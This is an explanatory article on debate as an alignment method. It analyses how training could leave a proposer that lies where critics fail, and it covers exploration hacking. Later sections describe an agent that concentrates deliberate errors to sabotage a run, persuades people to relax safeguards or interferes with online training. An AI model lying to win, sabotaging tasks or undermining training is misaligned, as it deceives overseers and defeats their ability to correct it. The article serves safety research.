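To judge whether training has converged, developers would look for diminishing returns and check that the outputs look roughly reasonable. One reader of UK AISI's forum version of the sketch doubted that developers would see a clear end point, since more reinforcement learning would probably keep making the debaters somewhat stronger. Developers would then need another way to decide how much skill is enough.

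The last part has the weakest support. Buhl and colleagues note that an algorithm can find the equilibrium of a tabular Stackelberg game in time proportional to the game's size. A tabular game is one whose payoffs fit in a table, with a row for each strategy of one player and a column for each strategy of the other. They call this weak evidence, because debate is not tabular. A debater's policy covers every debate it might have. Even if a policy made only one yes-or-no choice on each of 100 questions, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> possible policies, too many for an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the table.

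They also give a reason to expect models to learn debate slowly. A model may know an answer through heuristics, meaning patterns it picked up from many examples, and turning that knowledge into a deductive argument could take a very large tree of subclaims. Lechner and colleagues argue that an AI system's advantage over people will probably lie more in what it has learned about the world than in raw computing power. If so, the questions developers most want help with are also the ones where the model's reasons are hardest to write down.

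Training could also get stuck in local minima, but Buhl and colleagues guess that exploration hacking is the main danger. They call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for supporting evidence empty.

### Three ways to fall short

The consequences of a learnability gap depend on who fails to learn.

Sometimes neither debater learns much, as when Guan and Hou's prover barely changed in 100 rounds. The reward stays low, so developers can see that training has failed, and the result is mostly wasted money. But a pretrained model that never learned to debate may still write excellent code, and debate training would have done nothing to make that code trustworthy.

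A learnability gap is more dangerous when it is one-sided, so that the proposer learns to make false claims but the critic never learns to refute them. The proposer's reward climbs and levels off, and its answers look reasonable, so all the evidence of convergence in the sketch would be present.

Training may also stop near the honest equilibrium and leave some errors behind. The sketch allows for this, since it asks only for an approximate equilibrium, but a small shortfall in reward can hide a large shortfall in honesty. The corrected version of prover-estimator debate gives an idea of the scale. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixed an error in their main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Stability now limits how much the verdict can change when each subclaim has at most a small chance of being wrong, and its parameter ρ can be larger than 1. For a majority vote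 in which two thirds of the studies agree, ρ is 4. With *d* levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 1 − 5ε of the questions, provided that both policies are within

ε / ρ<sup>*d* + 1</sup>

of the best payoff available to them. (With ε = 0.1 the guarantee is now 50%, down from 60% in the earlier version, and the fixed factor in the estimator's size has grown from 2<sup>2*q*</sup> to 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims.)

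With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, for an accuracy above 95%, the policies must be within 0.0000024 of optimal in a game whose last round alone can be worth a full point. If payoffs vary by half a point from one debate to the next, measuring the average that precisely would take about 40 billion debates. Policies further from equilibrium may still be honest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

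### When a lie pays better than the truth

The one-sided gap can be put in numbers. Suppose an honest answer wins a debate with probability *h*. If the proposer gives a false answer instead, the critic exposes it with probability *q* (no longer the number of subclaims), and otherwise the false answer wins. Lying then pays whenever

1 − *q* > *h*, or equivalently *q* < 1 − *h*

Suppose *h* is 0.8, so honest answers lose one debate in five, perhaps because the judge misunderstands them. If the critic exposes 10% of lies, the liar wins 90% of debates, which is still more than 80%. Honesty is the better policy only if the critic exposes more than 20% of lies.

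The table shows how training would change a proposer that starts by lying 1% of the time, if the critic does not improve and each round of training keeps only the winning answers. Each round then multiplies the odds of a lie by (1 − *q*)/*h*.

| Lies the critic exposes | Debates a lie wins | Share of lies after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% |
| 15% | 85% | 17% |
| 20% | 80% | 1% |
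| 30% | 70% | about 0.001% |

As lies become more common, a real critic might well improve because it gets more practice at refuting them. This could close the gap without intervention. The gap would stay open if the critic almost never samples the refutation or cannot feasibly compute one.

The threshold depends on *h* as much as on the critic. If better explanations raised the honest win rate to 95%, the critic would need to expose only 5% of lies, so helping a judge follow true arguments can help as much as training a better critic. The threshold can also be met when *h* is low. The overcautious judge in Arcadia Alignment's argument accepts only 10% of correct solutions but rejects 98% of wrong ones, above the 90% the formula requires.

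An average value of *q* can be misleading, however, because the proposer can choose its lies. Suppose there are 100 kinds of false claim, and the critic exposes 95% of the claims in 99 kinds but only 5% in the other. The critic's average is 94%, but that one kind of lie wins 95% of its debates, and training will favour it wherever it can be used. Buhl and colleagues describe a plausible candidate for this kind of lie. A prover could use a word in different senses in two subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion does not follow. A human who checks a single subclaim at the end would see nothing wrong, and prover-estimator debate does not penalise inconsistencies between subclaims.

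### Debaters with the same limits

The two debaters are often the same network. This should help against lies that require the liar to know where the flaw is, because a flaw too subtle for the critic to find should also be too subtle for the proposer. But many lies don't require that knowledge, and in the interval argument about RSA-2048, the liar never needs to know a factor. Training can also reinforce false answers without any intent to lie. The proposer may sample an answer that happens to be false, win with it, and become more likely to give similar answers.

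Prover-estimator debate uses this shared ignorance to help the judge, but this works only if the estimator learns how much to doubt each subclaim. If training produces an estimator that doubts them too little, the prover's ignorance no longer protects the judge.

Li and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their responder picks subclaims by a fixed rule and has no refutations to learn. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, *q* is at least 1/1,024 in a single debate, which is enough to favor honesty if an honest proposer never loses. But if the proposer can find a suitable tree of subclaims for only 80% of the answers it knows, *h* is 0.8 over all questions, and always making things up does better than honesty in single debates.

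Repeating the debate helps in this case. If an answer has to survive every debate, 229 debates are enough to catch more than 20% of lies, while honest answers with a good tree still survive. Repetition does not help if the honest side loses a random fifth of its debates. If the truth survives one debate with probability *h* and a lie with probability 1 − *q*, they survive *m* debates with probabilities *h*<sup>*m*</sup> and (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so whichever is more likely to survive one debate is also more likely to survive all *m*.

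Even in the favourable case, a proposer that can tell the two kinds of question apart can do better than either policy by answering honestly when it has a tree and inventing one when it does not. An honest answer without a tree always loses.

### Giving no answer

Letting the system decline to answer solves only part of the problem. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate returns no answer when an argument is too unstable, so instability makes the system less useful but not less safe. This covers true claims that the model cannot defend robustly. But if a false claim has an argument that looks robust and the critic is weak, the protocol still returns the false claim as its answer.

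Paying the proposer to decline does not remove the difficulty. Let declining earn a reward of *a*. To deter lies, *a* must be at least 1 − *q*. To keep the system answering questions when it has an honest answer, *a* must be below *h*. With *h* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.3, any reward from 0.7 up to 0.8 will do. With *q* = 0.1, declining has to earn at least 0.9 to deter lies, and then it also beats an honest answer, so the system declines everything. A suitable reward exists only when *q* is greater than 1 − *h*, which is exactly when lying did not pay in the first place. (Payments that depend on the question could do better, but someone would have to know which questions the model can answer.)

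Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to check whether training as a whole has succeeded. An honest prover with stable arguments can earn at least 1/ρ<sup>*d* + 1</sup> on average, while a prover that cannot find such arguments earns less than a known threshold. But the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff holds against the estimator in the proof. Against a poorly trained estimator, a dishonest prover may earn more than the threshold, and the check would then indicate success even though training had failed.

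### Errors on average and errors on purpose

The sketch assumes a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions cannot do much damage, so the agent does not have to be perfectly honest. While the agent is in use, every answer and action goes through a debate, and developers train the agent on the verdicts at regular intervals.

Let *L* be the greatest loss that one decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions between updates and *T* the total number of decisions. Leaving constants aside, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most

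*L k* √*T* + ε′ *L T*

The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations, which grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second is the loss from errors that remain at equilibrium, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With *k* = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the two are equal after a million decisions, at 10,000 times *L* each. After that, the residual errors account for most of the loss, and more online training does not reduce them.

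A one-sided gap weakens this reply more. Online training uses the same verdicts as the original training, so it also rewards lies that win debates in deployment. The bound keeps the agent close to what the debate rewards, which is close to the truth only if claims 1 and 2 hold.

The final paper goes through several debates as an extra check, and developers use it only if it passes all of them. Suppose honest papers pass each debate 80% of the time and false ones 90%, and the results are independent. Then 11% of the honest papers and 35% of the false ones pass ten debates. If there were equal numbers of each to begin with, about three quarters of the papers that pass are false. Adding more debates increases that share as long as honest papers are less likely than false ones to pass each debate (*q* < 1 − *h*).

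Claim 4 raises a different problem, even when the error rate really is low. Suppose a run involves 10,000 actions, the agent errs in 0.1% of them, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If the errors fall at random, a run contains about ten, and the chance of 30 or more is roughly one in four million. But an agent with the same average error rate could make no errors in two runs out of three and 30 well-chosen errors in the other. Resetting the datacentre would not prevent this, because the agent could decide at random at the start of each run whether to sabotage it, without remembering earlier ones.

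The research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team acknowledges that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, whereas the worst case for safety is a model that controls which failures occur. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as the setting allows. This is suitably cautious about each error but does not settle how many errors can occur in one run. In the discussion of the sketch's forum version, one of its authors agreed that claim 4 was the sketch's weakest part and added that the agent might persuade people to relax the set-up or might interfere with the online training.

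None of this applies to high-stakes uses, where a single error could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues hope to apply similar training to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they say this would be only a partial solution.

### Evidence from outside the debate

Because the theory has gaps, Buhl and colleagues would combine it with tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. Several independent arguments can be convincing together even if each has flaws.

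Behavioural tests measure ordinary dishonesty well. If a model answers 3,000 test questions without lying, developers can be 95% confident that it lies on fewer than one in a thousand questions of that kind. But someone must know the right answers to grade the test, and questions with known answers are mostly ones on which a lie can be exposed. A proposer that has learned to lie only where critics fail could therefore pass easily. For the same reason, the debate experiments in mathematics provide little evidence about open-ended tasks, which Kenton and colleagues list as an important next step.

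Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, does not depend on a known answer in the same way. It might show that a model gives one answer while internally treating another as true, which would help against deliberate lies and exploration hacking. It would help much less if the model has learned to make a kind of claim that wins, with no internal sign that the claim is false. UK AISI's alignment team is also unsure whether interpretability will scale to a sufficient understanding of advanced models.

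Such evidence adds less the more its failures overlap. Two checks that each miss a tenth of bad systems will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same systems. Some overlap seems likely, because a question on which nobody can find the flaw in a false answer is hard for the critic, the human judge and the test designer.

### What the Alignment Project asks of learning theory

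Many of these gaps appear as research questions in the learning-theory agenda that UK AISI published for the Alignment Project. Among other things, it asks:

- whether learning theory can detect that models are at a local minimum;
- how to keep the error rate at ε during deployment;
- how to limit what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases;
- whether a system can decline unsafe questions while its total regret stays bounded and the overseer still learns as much as possible.

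The agenda also asks for a learning rate that guarantees convergence to honest play. This would help with cycling and instability, but it could not help a critic find a refutation as well hidden as ten switches among 50, because the gradient would contain almost no information about the refutation at any learning rate. A more speculative idea in the agenda is that each extra consistency rule for debaters excludes false arguments faster than true ones. If that were right, developers could raise *q* by adding rules without lowering *h* as much. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on this idea and asks for both a formal statement and an experiment.

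Existing mathematics falls far short of describing the networks that developers train. The alignment team observes in its agenda that learning theory can be used to show when training converges near the optimum, but only in convex problems, roughly those whose error surface is shaped like a single bowl. The team is more hopeful about singular learning theory, which is closer to describing real networks.

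Two papers have made some progress since the sketch appeared in 2025. With Li and colleagues' protocol, developers no longer have to keep an estimator close to its best response while the prover changes. Lechner and colleagues' theory treats the debaters as learners, though not ones that use gradient descent. Both papers clarify what training would have to achieve, but neither shows that training a neural network achieves it.

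The problem has also attracted funding and researchers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the Alignment Project's first grants and a total of £27 million in funding. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on an optimiser designed to reach different solutions with known probabilities. For claim 1, this could let developers calculate how likely training is to stop at each solution instead of guessing, but they would still need to know which solutions are honest. Applications are closed, and according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Irving and Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, have since joined researchers in singular learning theory to found Resolution, a nonprofit that aims for higher confidence in alignment than current methods give.
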